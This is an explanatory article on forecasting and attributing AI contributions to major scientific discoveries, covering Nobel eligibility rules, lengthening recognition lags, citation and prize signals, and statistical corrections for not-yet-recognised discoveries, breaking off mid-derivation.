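# Forecasting and Attributing AI Contributions to Major Scientific Discoveries

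## Discovery, recognition and credit as three separate events

AI systems now contribute to important scientific results by predicting the shapes of proteins, searching for mathematical proofs, writing analysis code and, in some laboratories, choosing the next experiment. Forecasters want to know how soon and how often AI will contribute to major discoveries. Prize committees, historians and the scientists involved have the harder task of deciding how much of a given discovery came from the machine and how much from the people who built it, directed it or checked its output. Both groups borrow tools from research on how science rewards people, because prize records give names and dates going back more than a century.

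Someone makes a discovery, and specialists come to see it as a major one, often long afterwards. Then a committee or learned society names the people responsible. These three events happen at different times, and any one of them can fail while the others succeed.

In 1973, Ralph Steinman, a Canadian immunologist, and Zanvil Cohn, who headed the laboratory where Steinman worked, described the dendritic cell, which alerts the rest of the immune system to an invader. The Nobel medicine committee chose Steinman for a prize in October 2011, three days after he died. The Local recounts that the committee did not know of his death. The rules exclude the dead, but the Nobel Foundation let the award stand. Cohn had died in 1993 and received no share. Whether either man got a Nobel Prize for the discovery depended on when he died and when the news reached Stockholm.

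A major discovery is a result that specialists judge, at the time or later, to be as important as those that leading prizes honour. The Nobel Foundation's statutes similarly require that experience or expert scrutiny has shown a work's outstanding importance. In Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, gave looser criteria: a discovery should be useful, have a rich impact and open a door to further understanding. Such effects take time to show because other scientists must first build on the discovery. This partly explains the recognition lag, the time between a discovery's publication and its formal recognition, usually by a prize. Steinman's recognition lag was 38 years.

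A contribution is what a person or system did towards a discovery. Credit is the recognition that others give for it, and it can be larger or smaller than the contribution. Cohn received no Nobel credit. In large teams the opposite can happen, with one person receiving credit for work done by many. The American Physical Society gave its 2026 medal, its largest prize, to Francis Halzen, principal investigator of IceCube, a neutrino detector that fills a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. The citation in WIPAC's *Prof. Francis Halzen honored with the 2026 APS Medal* covers both the leadership of the observatory and the discovery of high-energy neutrinos from space, though a large international collaboration runs the detector and analyses its data.

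### The Nobel rules

Alfred Nobel imagined a single winner for the physics prize and almost no lag between discovery and award. His 1895 will gives the physics share to "the person who shall have made the most important discovery or invention" and specifies that the prizes reward benefits conferred in the preceding year.

The statutes loosened both conditions. They permit awards for older work if its significance has only recently become apparent, which in practice lets committees wait for decades. They also permit sharing, and Scientific American notes that Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman shared the physics prize as early as 1902. A committee may split a prize between two separate works, and two or three people may share the award for one work, but no prize may go to more than three people. This limit dates from an 1898 settlement with Nobel's heirs, who stipulated that no prize be divided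 into more than three.

Since 1974 the Nobel statutes have ruled out posthumous awards. Before then, only two people had won after their deaths, the poet Erik Axel Karlfeldt in 1931 and Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary general, in 1961. Someone who dies between the October announcement and the December ceremony keeps the prize.

The word "person" in Nobel's will makes it awkward to award a prize to an AI. The statutes let each prize-awarding body decide whether its prize may go to an institution or association, and the peace prize often does. Cristianini's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* raises the possibility that other non-human entities could also be eligible, and suggests that the matter might come down to technicalities and legalities. The present wording seems to leave little room for this. A company or laboratory could plausibly count as an institution, but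 a model that the company runs could not, unless the law came to treat it as a person. The awards so far fit that reading, as the committees have honoured people for making AI but have not honoured an AI for making a discovery. In 2024 the physics prize went to pioneers of machine learning, and half of the chemistry prize went to the researchers behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

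### Augmentation, automation and four classes of system

AI can make scientists more productive (augmentation) or do research tasks in their place (research automation), and the resulting papers may be identical. AFP's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026) reports that two of that year's medicine laureates favoured augmentation on 6 December 2026. They said AI can unlock discoveries, provided that researchers use it as a tool and do not rely on it entirely.

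The boundary may move, though. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where the AI was already better than the person, human involvement often lowered the result. The experiments covered tasks such as decision-making and content creation, so they are only a loose guide to laboratory work. King draws the same lesson from chess, where human help was valuable while programs were weak but could become useless or harmful as they improved. If science follows that path, AI will augment scientists only for a time, and forecasters still have to estimate how long.

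King, who works at Cambridge and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, also sorts the systems into four classes that partly overlap.

| Class | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientific assistant | Supports particular activities, such as literature search, data analysis or prediction, under close human direction | A tool that reads microscope images |
| Agentic scientific system | Plans and carries out research in many steps on a computer, and may write the report | The AI Scientist, a program for machine-learning research |
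| Self-driving laboratory | Chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a fixed domain, using each result to pick the next | Eve, a robot that screens drug candidates |
| AI Scientist | Forms hypotheses, tests them, interprets the results and revises its theories, with a stated degree of autonomy | Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes |

Product names are a poor guide to a system's class. The AI Scientist is classed as agentic because it works only in software and mostly makes small improvements to existing machine-learning code. Adam, from the 2000s, is older and narrower, but it completed the full cycle from hypothesis to physical experiment and back.

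Researchers disagree about how much that loop is worth. King, who led the project that built Adam, describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Hiroaki Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, called Adam and Eve highly automated but not autonomous, because people had designed both the problem and the procedure in detail. King and Kitano can both be right if autonomy comes in degrees. King's scale rates how much of the research process a system carries out without human direction, from 0 to 5. A level 3 system runs its own experiments on a question that people have set, which sounds very much like Adam. A level 5 system finds important problems itself and invents the concepts and methods to attack them.

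The scale measures a system's autonomy, not the value of its results. King points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or mistaken work. A forecast about AI in science therefore has to specify both how autonomous the system is and how important the result is, and much public argument includes only one.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The best-known attempt to specify both is Kitano's. Kitano, a biologist who is now chief executive of Sony AI, had helped to found RoboCup, the robot football tournament, and believed that AI research moves fastest when it has an audacious target. *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (Kitano, 2016) proposed such a target for science, an AI system that makes major biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize or something greater. The article set no deadline for this and mentioned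 2050 only as the date by which RoboCup's robots are to beat the World Cup winners. The name Nobel Turing Challenge and the 2050 target for science appear in the 2021 paper, which also dropped the restriction to biomedicine.

To meet the Challenge, a machine must carry out research highly autonomously and produce discoveries at scale. It must also choose strategically what to study, and explain to others the value of a discovery, the methods and reasoning behind it, and its applications and social implications. A single lucky discovery would not be enough, because Kitano wants a continuous flow of them.

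The second requirement is harder to meet. A program that searches a million candidate molecules for the one its operators want may satisfy much of the first, but choosing the disease, or noticing that the search rests on a wrong idea, belongs to the second. In the 2016 article, Kitano argues that asking the right question matters so much to human scientists because their time and money are limited, and that a machine able to generate and test enormous numbers of hypotheses would need that skill less. In the 2021 paper, he concedes that the number of possible hypotheses in science, unlike the number of positions in chess or Go, has no clear limit, that the data are often inaccurate, and that each test may be slow and costly.

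King's 2026 version adds conditions about evidence. The machine must contribute the decisive idea, not merely retrieve it. Other groups must verify the result independently, and a log must show who or what made each important choice. The success must also be repeatable on more than one problem.

Neither Kitano nor King requires a medal. Kitano calls winning the prize a symbolic target, and for King the standard is work of comparable importance. The Challenge therefore concerns the first of the three events, discovery, and borrows the Nobel's name only to say how good the discovery must be. (Kitano's paper does contain one half-serious sign of success from the other end of the chain: the day when the Nobel committee has to be on guard against confusion over who, or what, a candidate is.)

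The distinction matters when anybody turns the Challenge into a forecasting question. Suppose a machine makes a Nobel-quality discovery in 2045, and recognition takes as long as it did for Steinman. The prize is then awarded in 2083, and under the present rules it goes to people. The answer to "Will an AI make a Nobel-quality discovery by 2050?" is yes, but the answer to both "Will a discovery made by an AI have won a Nobel Prize by 2050?" and "Will an AI be a Nobel laureate by 2050?" is no. In a headline, all three could be mistaken for the same question. They differ in their resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the answer to a forecasting question is yes or no.

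### Why forecasters look to prizes

Asking experts directly would be faster than waiting for a prize, but many of the people best placed to judge AI's scientific work are also building it. Sam Rodriques, chief executive of FutureHouse, a laboratory that aims to build AI able to run research by itself, told Nature in 2025, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". King, an organiser of the Challenge, thought it almost certain that AI would become good enough to win Nobel Prizes and wondered whether that would take 10 years or 50. Either may be right, but people who sell or build such systems have an interest in how "Nobel-worthy" is applied, and companies announce their own results in their own terms.

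A Nobel committee judges importance from outside the AI companies. Candidates need a written nomination from someone the prize-awarding body considers competent, and nobody may nominate themselves. If no work meets the required standard in a given year, the body carries the prize money over. The same institutions have awarded the prizes since 1901, so forecasters have a long series of decisions to compare. King's criteria for the Challenge similarly call for significance to be assessed by independent experts and by the later course of science.

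The list of laureates also has drawbacks. The judgement comes late, so the list in any year mostly reflects science from an earlier period, when AI did little. It names only people, so a laureate who used AI as a modest aid would look the same as one who supervised a machine that did nearly everything. King would settle such cases by examining what the machine caused, using a detailed log as evidence, but the list doesn't provide one.

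The Nobel record is also small, with at most three laureates a year in each field. Nobel's will provided for no prize in mathematics or computer science, where AI has contributed a great deal. Covering those fields requires other awards, each with its own rules and practices.

The prize-awarding bodies must keep nominations and their experts' assessments secret, and historians can ask to see the files only after 50 years. So if no machine-made discovery has won, a forecaster cannot tell whether the committee rejected one or nobody nominated one. The files on the 2026 prizes will stay closed until at least 2076, 26 years after the Challenge's deadline.

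## How long recognition takes

The year of every Nobel Prize is public, unlike the nominations, and researchers can usually find the year of the work behind it. Measuring the recognition lag is still difficult because the committees do not systematically name the papers that earned a prize. Researchers therefore have to choose a starting date, and their choice can change the measured lag by decades.

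### A century of lengthening lags

*The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measures the time between discovery and award for Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine. The researchers dated each discovery using the Nobel Foundation's website. Where the website left the winning publication unclear, they used the year of the laureate's most relevant paper on Google Scholar and also consulted biographies. They plotted each delay against the year of the award. Plotting by year of discovery would have made recent work seem to win quickly, because slower cases have not won yet (statisticians call this gap in the data right truncation).

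To each field they fitted an exponential curve:

lag(t) = c × exp(αt)

Here t is the year of the award, c sets the overall level, and α is the rate at which the lag grows. They chose an exponential because a straight line missed the data systematically and the slope kept getting steeper. The fitted α was 0.012 in physics, which means the typical lag grew by about 1.2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 58 years. In both chemistry and medicine, α was 0.008, so the lag grew by about 0.8% a year, which doubles it in 87 years.

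They also classified each prize as quick or slow. Using logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes, they confirmed that slow prizes were becoming more common in all three fields.

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | After more than 20 years, before 1940 | After more than 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
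| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

Physics changed most, with its shares of quick prizes (less than 10 years after the discovery) and slow prizes (more than 20 years) nearly swapping. Medicine now has the smallest shares of both, so about 42% of its prizes come 10 to 20 years after the discovery, compared with about 25% in physics.

Becattini and colleagues applied the same kind of curve to laureates' ages. They projected that by the end of this century the average age at the award in physics and chemistry would reach American life expectancy. The statutes rule out posthumous awards, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely. "It has to stop at some point," Santo Fortunato, one of the team, told Nature (reprinted in Scientific American as *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*). The curve summarises past awards without modelling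 what causes the trend, so forecasters should be wary of extending it far.

In the decade before that article appeared in September 2023, chemistry laureates had waited an average of 30 years, the longest of the three fields, and medicine laureates 26, the shortest. A separate count for 2010 to 2019 gives averages of 30 years in chemistry, 29 in medicine and 28 in physics, up from 16, 13 and 12 in the 1950s. This second count dates work that spanned several years by its midpoint, which may explain some of the difference between the medicine figures.

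Averages over the whole history of the prizes are much lower. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* gives 21 years for chemistry and 20 each for medicine and physics, even though it counts from the earliest key research. Individual lags ranged from one year to 49 in chemistry, 56 in medicine and 61 in physics. A forecaster who used the all-time average for a chemistry discovery made today would expect the prize about nine years too soon, even if lags stopped growing.

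### The prizes of 2024 to 2026

For the nine science prizes since then, the length of the wait depends heavily on the starting date. Francis Halzen, who won the 2026 physics prize, first presented the idea of catching neutrinos in South Pole ice in 1988, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026). Engineers finished the IceCube detector in 2011, and *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics for cosmic neutrino detection* (Fattaruso, 2026) dates the first detections of high-energy neutrinos to 2013. Halzen therefore waited 38 years from the idea, or 13 years from the first detections.

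The chemistry prize went to Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai for reactions that favour one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2026) traces the work from Kagan's first step in 1986, through Soai's key paper of 1995, to a reaction in 2003 that produced only one form. In medicine, Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel shared the prize for optogenetics, the use of light to switch nerve cells on and off. Hegemann and Nagel reported in 2003 that a light-sensitive channel from algae could trigger electrical signals in other cells, and Deisseroth's group put it into nerve cells in 2005 (张, *神经元有了“光控开关”？*, Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

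| Prize | Work | First and last key dates | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2024 | Neural networks for machine learning | 1982, 1985 | 42 or 39 |
| Chemistry 2024 | Protein design; protein structure prediction | 2003, 2021 | 21 or 3 |
| Medicine 2024 | MicroRNA, small molecules that regulate genes | 1993 | 31 |
| Physics 2025 | Quantum tunnelling in an electric circuit | 1985 | 40 |
| Chemistry 2025 | Metal–organic frameworks, highly porous crystals | 1989, 2003 | 36 or 22 |
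| Medicine 2025 | Cells that restrain the immune system | 1995, 2003 | 30 or 22 |
| Physics 2026 | High-energy neutrinos from space | 1988, 2013 | 38 or 13 |
| Chemistry 2026 | Mirror-image selection in reactions | 1986, 2003 | 40 or 23 |
| Medicine 2026 | Optogenetics | 2003, 2005 | 23 or 21 |

The nine lags average 33 years counted from the first date and 24 counted from the last. The only lag under ten years is for AlphaFold, which shared the 2024 chemistry prize with work on protein design. Nine prizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the committees have begun to recognize work sooner.

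### Why some discoveries wait longer

One explanation is that good candidates are piling up. A prize can honour at most two works, and committees often choose only one. In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, Schindler (2025) counted 71 separately cited achievements in the 53 physics prizes from 1972 to 2024, or about 1.3 a year. Meanwhile, the number of working physicists has grown greatly. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, told *Nature* that breakthroughs may be arriving faster than committees can reward them.

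Becattini and colleagues lean toward the view that major discoveries in fundamental science are becoming rarer, so committees must reach further back to find worthy ones. They considered a backlog as an alternative explanation, but think it fits badly with how quickly some modern discoveries still win prizes, such as graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. They also argue that if breakthroughs were as common as ever, recent decades should have produced more advances on the scale of relativity.

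Neither argument is conclusive. Committees facing a long backlog could move an outstanding discovery to the front, which would produce a few quick prizes among many slow ones. People may also need decades to judge which recent advances rank with relativity. Lags alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a shortage of new discoveries and a surplus of old ones both raise the average. The difference matters for forecasts about AI because, if AI multiplies major discoveries while the number of prizes stays fixed, a backlog would grow and lengthen the lag.

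A 2022 econometric analysis of Nobel Prizes awarded in the three sciences and economics since 1945 tested several explanations at once for the length of the wait. The factors were the winning work's citations by the time of the award, whether the laureate had already won another leading prize, the laureate's gender and age at doctorate, whether the Nobel was shared, whether the work came from Scandinavia, and how fast the field's main professional society was growing.

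The effects were modest. Across all fields, 1% more citations was associated with a 0.13% shorter wait. Doubling a paper's citations would therefore mean a wait about 9% shorter, or two to three years off a 28-year lag. Winning an earlier major prize was associated with a 14% shorter wait, and sharing the Nobel was associated with a 23% shorter wait. Gender and age at doctorate made no clear difference in the combined data. In physics and chemistry, faster growth in society membership was associated with longer waits, as a backlog would produce, though membership is only a rough proxy for the number of people who deserve a prize.

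Even with all this in the model, the wait grew by 2.2% a year and large gaps remained between fields. Economics laureates waited longest, perhaps because their prize began only in 1969, with a backlog of earlier work to recognize. The combined model also failed a standard test for missing or wrongly specified variables. It left out the laureate's age, which probably matters because age at the award includes the wait. Such a model is poorly suited to predicting future waits, though it can describe past ones.

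The wait for experimental confirmation explains more of the individual cases. Gingras and Wallace (2008), in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, note that theorists almost never receive the physics prize until experiments have rigorously confirmed their theories. Peter Higgs and François Englert published their theory of how particles acquire mass in 1964. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the predicted boson in 2012, and Higgs and Englert received the prize a year later. Nearly all of that 49-year lag was the time it took to build a machine powerful enough to detect the boson.

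In medicine, a discovery is often confirmed through use. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 how to modify messenger RNA so that the body would tolerate it. They won a Nobel Prize 18 years later, less than three years after the arrival of the COVID-19 vaccines that relied on their method. The Nature article of September 2023 mentioned speculation that the inventors of such vaccines might soon win, three days before the committee announced their prize.

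#### Whether theory or observation came first

Schindler, a philosopher of science at Aarhus University, examined whether the wait for recognition depends on whether observation or theory came first. The study covers 33 physics discoveries of a new kind of thing, or a new property of one, and leaves out prizes for instruments and for general theory. In 19 of the discoveries, scientists observed something unexpected and explained it later. In the other 14, theorists predicted the phenomenon before experimenters found it. Schindler treats a discovery as complete once scientists have both the observation and an explanation that is at least partly right.

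| Median time in years | Observation first (19 discoveries) | Theory first (14 discoveries) |
|---|---|---|
| Between observation and explanation | 1 | 38 |
| From completed discovery to prize | 15.5 | 7 |
| From first step to prize | 20 | 52 |

Once a discovery was complete, the committee took more than twice as long to reward it if the observation came before the theory. Schindler attributes this to the time specialists need to decide whether the explanation of an unpredicted phenomenon is right. If theorists have been discussing a phenomenon for decades, most of that work is done before anyone observes it.

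The planet 51 Pegasi b met with such doubt after Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz reported it in 1995 as the first planet found around a Sun-like star. It was the size of Jupiter but far too close to its star to fit the accepted account of how planets form, and many astronomers suspected that pulsations or spots on the star were producing the signal. Queloz recalled that the scepticism lasted for years. He and Mayor shared in the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2019.

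Prizes take longer for discoveries that began with an observation only if the wait is counted from the completed discovery. In the same data, theory-first discoveries take a median of 52 years from the first step, against 20 for observation-first ones, because experimenters needed so long to test the predictions.

Besides doubt, the theorists' age may be part of the reason. Theorists are often old by the time experimenters confirm an old theory, and a committee that cannot honour the dead has good reason to hurry. Higgs, for example, was 84 when he received the prize. The groups are also small, and with only 14 theory-first cases, a few different decisions could noticeably move the median.

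Scepticism does not always delay a prize. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and they won the Nobel Prize in 1987. Physicists now consider the explanation proposed at the time inadequate, and this is the only case in Schindler's sample where the prize came before anyone correctly understood the phenomenon. But specialists could easily repeat the measurement, and superconductivity was already familiar.

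### Signals that arrive sooner

Forecasters who cannot wait 30 years look for evidence that arrives within five or ten. Citations are the easiest to collect. Gingras and Wallace ranked the 500 most cited physicists and chemists in each year from 1900 to 2006 and tracked the Nobel laureates' ranks before and after their prizes. Up to 1945, future winners rose steeply in the rankings and peaked around the year of the award. After 1970 this rise almost disappeared, and most winners no longer appeared in the top 500. Gingras and Wallace concluded that predicting winners from citations had become "almost futile".

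They attribute this to the growth of science and its division into specialities. Physicists in fields such as particle physics collect far more citations than those in optics or astrophysics, while the committee spreads its prizes more evenly. In 1995, Eric Cornell, Wolfgang Ketterle and Carl Wieman created Bose–Einstein condensates, clouds of atoms so cold that they behave as a single quantum object. They won the physics prize only six years later, in 2001, though all three ranked extremely low across physics as a whole.

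The method probably underestimates how well citations can predict prizes. Gingras and Wallace left out Nature and Science, where many famous discoveries appear, and compared people across a whole discipline. Ranking scientists within their own speciality should work better, but Gingras and Wallace doubted that any refinement would make prediction succeed. They also excluded medicine because its committee often rewards practical applications.

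Citations identify important papers better than they predict Nobel laureates. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) describes an analysis by Wolfgang Glänzel, Eugene Garfield and others of about half a million papers from 1980, which found that nearly all the significant ones were well cited within three to five years. A forecaster who relied on citations would therefore miss few important papers but would also pick many that never win a prize. If only 1% of the papers in that analysis counted as highly cited, there would be about 5,000 candidates from one year, while the three science prizes can honour at most six works annually.

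Papers that citations miss can go unrecognized for a long time. Anthony van Raan, who studies citation patterns, named them sleeping beauties in 2004. He considers a paper to be in a deep sleep if it averages at most one citation a year, and a later version of his test requires more than five a year after it wakes. Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, had earlier proposed a different test, which required no more than 10 citations by the age of 10 and then a tenfold increase by the age of 20.

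Mir and Ausloos applied Garfield's and van Raan's tests for delayed recognition to Garfield's 1980 article on the subject. Other researchers cited the article only 10 times in 25 years. It then received 20 citations between 2007 and 2010, which makes it a sleeping beauty by van Raan's original test. It fails Garfield's test, which counts self-citations, because Garfield had cited it so often. It also falls just short of van Raan's later threshold, because it averaged exactly five citations a year after waking. Estimates of how many discoveries scientists overlook will depend heavily on which test is used. Even the neglect of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, long the standard example, is disputed, and Garfield argued in 1970 that it was exaggerated.

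Unlike citations, other prizes reflect expert judgement. The Lasker Awards, which American judges have given for medical research since 1945, have the longest record. By 2020, 89 Lasker winners had also won a Nobel science prize. A Lasker is therefore a useful sign that someone is a serious Nobel candidate, but it does little to predict when the Nobel will come. In the 2022 regressions, medicine laureates who already held a Lasker did not have clearly shorter waits than those without one.

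The Breakthrough Prizes, which technology billionaires have funded since 2012, can be faster still, partly because the judges accept less evidence. A special prize in 2019 honoured the three theorists who devised supergravity, an extension of Einstein's theory of gravity, in 1976. No experiment has confirmed the theory, so a Nobel physics committee would be very unlikely to reward it yet. Anyone who counts Breakthrough Prizes as early Nobels will include some theories that turn out to be wrong.

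Optogenetics shows another kind of error. The 2016 Breakthrough Prize for it went to Deisseroth and Edward Boyden, the first author of the 2005 paper on nerve cells. The 2021 Lasker went to Deisseroth, Hegemann and Dieter Oesterhelt, who had discovered a related light-driven protein in microbes. Oesterhelt died in 2022, and the 2026 Nobel went to Deisseroth, Hegemann and Nagel. All three prizes recognized the same discovery, the first about ten years before the Nobel, but only Deisseroth won all three. Early prizes are therefore a better guide to which discovery will win a Nobel than to who will share it.

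### Proofs and experiments

A mathematical proof needs no experiment to confirm it, but people still have to check it. In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Several teams spent about three years checking it before Perelman was offered a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for younger mathematicians, in 2006. He refused it. A formal proof, written so that a computer can verify every step, could remove most of that delay, but people would still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about.

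However, some prizes come slowly even when a result is certain. Andrew Wiles published the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians soon accepted it, but he did not receive the Abel Prize, one of the highest awards in mathematics, until 2016. The prize had existed only since the early 2000s, and its committee had many other great mathematicians to honour. When AI produces a proof that a computer can check at once, specialists may recognise it as a major discovery within weeks, but the most prestigious prizes could still take many years.

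Experimental science has no such shortcut. If an AI system proposes a new particle in 2026, and the idea is as good as those in Schindler's theory-first group, the historical median of 52 years would put the prize in 2078. If experimenters found the particle that same year, the median wait of seven years would put the prize in 2033. Most of the difference is the time needed to design, fund and build the experiment. Better AI might shorten that, but IceCube took 23 years from first proposal to finished detector, and much of the work on such a project is drilling, construction and fundraising.

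AI's contributions to mathematics will therefore probably win prizes long before equally important contributions to physics or biology do. Anyone who compared the fields by their prizes in the 2030s could easily conclude that AI was good at proofs and poor at experimental science, when the experiments had just not finished yet.

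## Forecasting when most discoveries are not yet recognised

A list of prize-winning discoveries is always incomplete for recent years, because some of the work that will win has not won yet. *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (Shoba, 2026) traces optogenetics to papers from 2002 and 2003 on light-sensitive proteins from algae. A list of Nobel-winning biology from the early 2000s would have lacked optogenetics in September 2026 but included it by mid-October. To count AI's major discoveries from prizes, forecasters have to estimate how much of the list is still missing, which requires knowing how long recognition takes.

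### From recognised discoveries to all discoveries

Let F(u) be the probability that a major discovery wins formal recognition within u years of publication. F starts near zero and rises with u. If F(20) = 0.4, 40% of major discoveries win formal recognition within 20 years.

Suppose scientists make N major discoveries in year t, and a forecaster counts the prizes in a later year T. The discoveries are then T − t years old, so the forecaster should expect N × F(T − t) of them to have won. Rearranging gives the correction for right truncation:

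estimated discoveries in year t = discoveries from year t recognised so far ÷ F(T − t)

Four recognised discoveries from 20 years ago would therefore imply about ten in all, if F(20) = 0.4.

Estimating F is harder, because the winners so far are a biased sample. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) explains the bias with deaths from COVID-19. A researcher who collected the records of everyone who had died of the disease by 5 April 2020 would include a patient who fell ill on 20 March only if the illness lasted less than 16 days, and one who fell ill on 31 March only if it lasted less than five. Recent patients would therefore seem to have died faster, even if the typical time from falling ill to death had not changed.

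Prize lists have the same bias towards fast cases. A discovery published in 2021 can be on the 2026 list only if it won within five years. AlphaFold did, and John Jumper, one of its developers, told an interviewer "I can't believe we're getting recognition this fast" (Nordic Life Science, *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper*). The other half of the 2024 chemistry Nobel went to David Baker, who had designed a wholly new protein in 2003 (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*, 2024). In 2006, when Baker's protein was as old as AlphaFold was at its award, it had not won a Nobel. The first winners from any new kind of research are the discoveries that committees could judge quickly, so their average wait for a prize is a poor guide to the rest.

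Researchers can avoid the bias by estimating the chance of each lag only from discoveries old enough for that lag to have been observed. The table gives invented numbers for a field at the end of 2019, assuming that recognition comes no later than two decades after the decade of discovery.

| Decade of discovery | Won in the same decade | Won one decade later | Won two decades later | Total so far |
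|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 2000s | 2 | 4 | not yet known | 6 |
| 2010s | 3 | not yet known | not yet known | 3 |

The totals halve each decade, but later discoveries have had less time to win, so the drop doesn't show that the field is declining. Only the 1990s discoveries have had time to show all three lags, and only 6 of their 12 winners had won by the end of the following decade. A forecaster should therefore assume that the 6 known winners from the 2000s are about half of an eventual 12.

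For the 2010s, the forecaster needs the share of eventual winners that win in the same decade as the discovery. Of the 12 discoveries from the 1990s and 2000s that won by the end of the following decade, 4 won in their own decade. Since half of all winners win by the end of the following decade, the share that win in their own decade is 4/12 × 1/2, or one sixth. The 3 discoveries from the 2010s that won in that decade therefore imply 18 eventual winners. The corrected counts are 12 for the 1990s, 12 for the 2000s and 18 for the 2010s, so the field is growing.

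*Nowcast-It* (Tariq, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides software that does this calculation for epidemics, following a method that actuaries devised in the 1980s to estimate insurance claims that customers had not yet reported. The result is very sensitive to the newest data. Each prize for work from the 2010s counts as six discoveries, so one fewer prize would cut the estimate for that decade from 18 to 12, and the estimates would no longer show growth.

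### The apparent collapse after 1990

People have drawn large conclusions from lists that were not corrected for delayed recognition. In 2018, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which was more important. They ended their graph with the 1980s because, by their count, only three discoveries made since 1990 had won. Their article, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), called this shortage "itself suggestive" of decline. The count looks low, since Bose–Einstein condensates, the accelerating expansion of the universe, neutrino oscillations, graphene and gravitational waves all date from after 1990 and had won the physics prize by 2018. Even so, the total was small compared with those for earlier decades.

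Schwichtenberg, a physicist by training, later sorted the Nobel Prizes by the decade of the winning work and found very little from the past three decades in physics, chemistry or medicine. Truncation alone would produce such a drop, so Schwichtenberg imagined making the same chart in 1980. That chart also dropped in its last years, but much of the important work from the 1950s and 1960s had already won prizes. Since lags had also lengthened, Schwichtenberg concluded that science had probably slowed dramatically.

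Comparing the two charts at the same distance from the present removes the part of the drop that comes from age alone, but it does not isolate the rate of discovery. The number of 20-year-old discoveries on a list is the number made multiplied by F(20), so a fall in either lowers the count. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, calculated that before the 1970s about 90% of the papers behind each year's science Nobels were less than 20 years old, and that by 2015 the figure was close to 50%. If F(20) fell by a similar proportion, a field that made discoveries at a steady rate would have about 44% fewer 20-year-old discoveries on its list.

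Clancy doubts that a backlog explains the fall, partly because important recent work still wins quickly, as Becattini and colleagues also argued. In addition, scientists surveyed by Collison and Nielsen rated discoveries from the 1980s no higher than those of earlier decades, even though researchers published far more papers in the 1980s and the best of a larger pool should be better.

The evidence about the 1980s was itself incomplete. Five of the nine Nobel science prizes awarded from 2024 to 2026 honour work whose first key date is in the 1980s, including neural networks, quantum tunnelling in circuits and Halzen's proposal for a detector in the ice. A 2018 survey of prize-winning discoveries could not have included any of this work. Adding it might not raise the decade's rating, because work that waits 40 years for a prize may be less striking than work that wins in ten. But the 1980s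 looked complete in 2018 and were still gaining winners eight years later. For the same reason, a chart of Nobel Prizes made in 2035 will show few for work from the 2020s, whether or not AI has transformed research.

### What an empty list means

Before AI's first prize in a field, the forecaster has no count to divide by F, but an empty list still limits how many discoveries there can have been. Suppose, for illustration, that F(5) = 0.05, so that one major discovery in 20 wins within five years. If AI made N major discoveries five years ago, the expected number of prizes so far is 0.05N. The number of rare, independent events follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing none is exp(−expected number). The chance of an empty list is therefore

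P(no prize) = exp(−0.05N)

At 95% confidence, a forecaster rules out any number of discoveries, N, for which there would be no prizes less than 5% of the time. The chance of no prizes is about exp(−0.05N), which falls to 5% when 0.05N is about 3, so the limit is N = 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. Seeing no prize after five years is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 60 discoveries.

The limit is looser still if AI made the discoveries throughout the five years, because most of them are then less than five years old. If F rises linearly from zero to 0.05, its average over the period is 0.025, and the limit doubles to 120 discoveries, or 24 a year.

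### When the first prize arrives

A question such as "Will a discovery made by an AI have won a Nobel Prize by 2050?" depends on the date of the first prize. The same reasoning gives its probability. Let r(t) be the number of major discoveries AI makes per year at time t, starting from year 0. In a short interval dt, AI makes r(t)dt discoveries, and a share F(T − t) of them wins by year T. Adding up all the intervals gives the expected number of prizes by year T:

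Λ(T) = ∫ r(t) F(T − t) dt, from t = 0 to T

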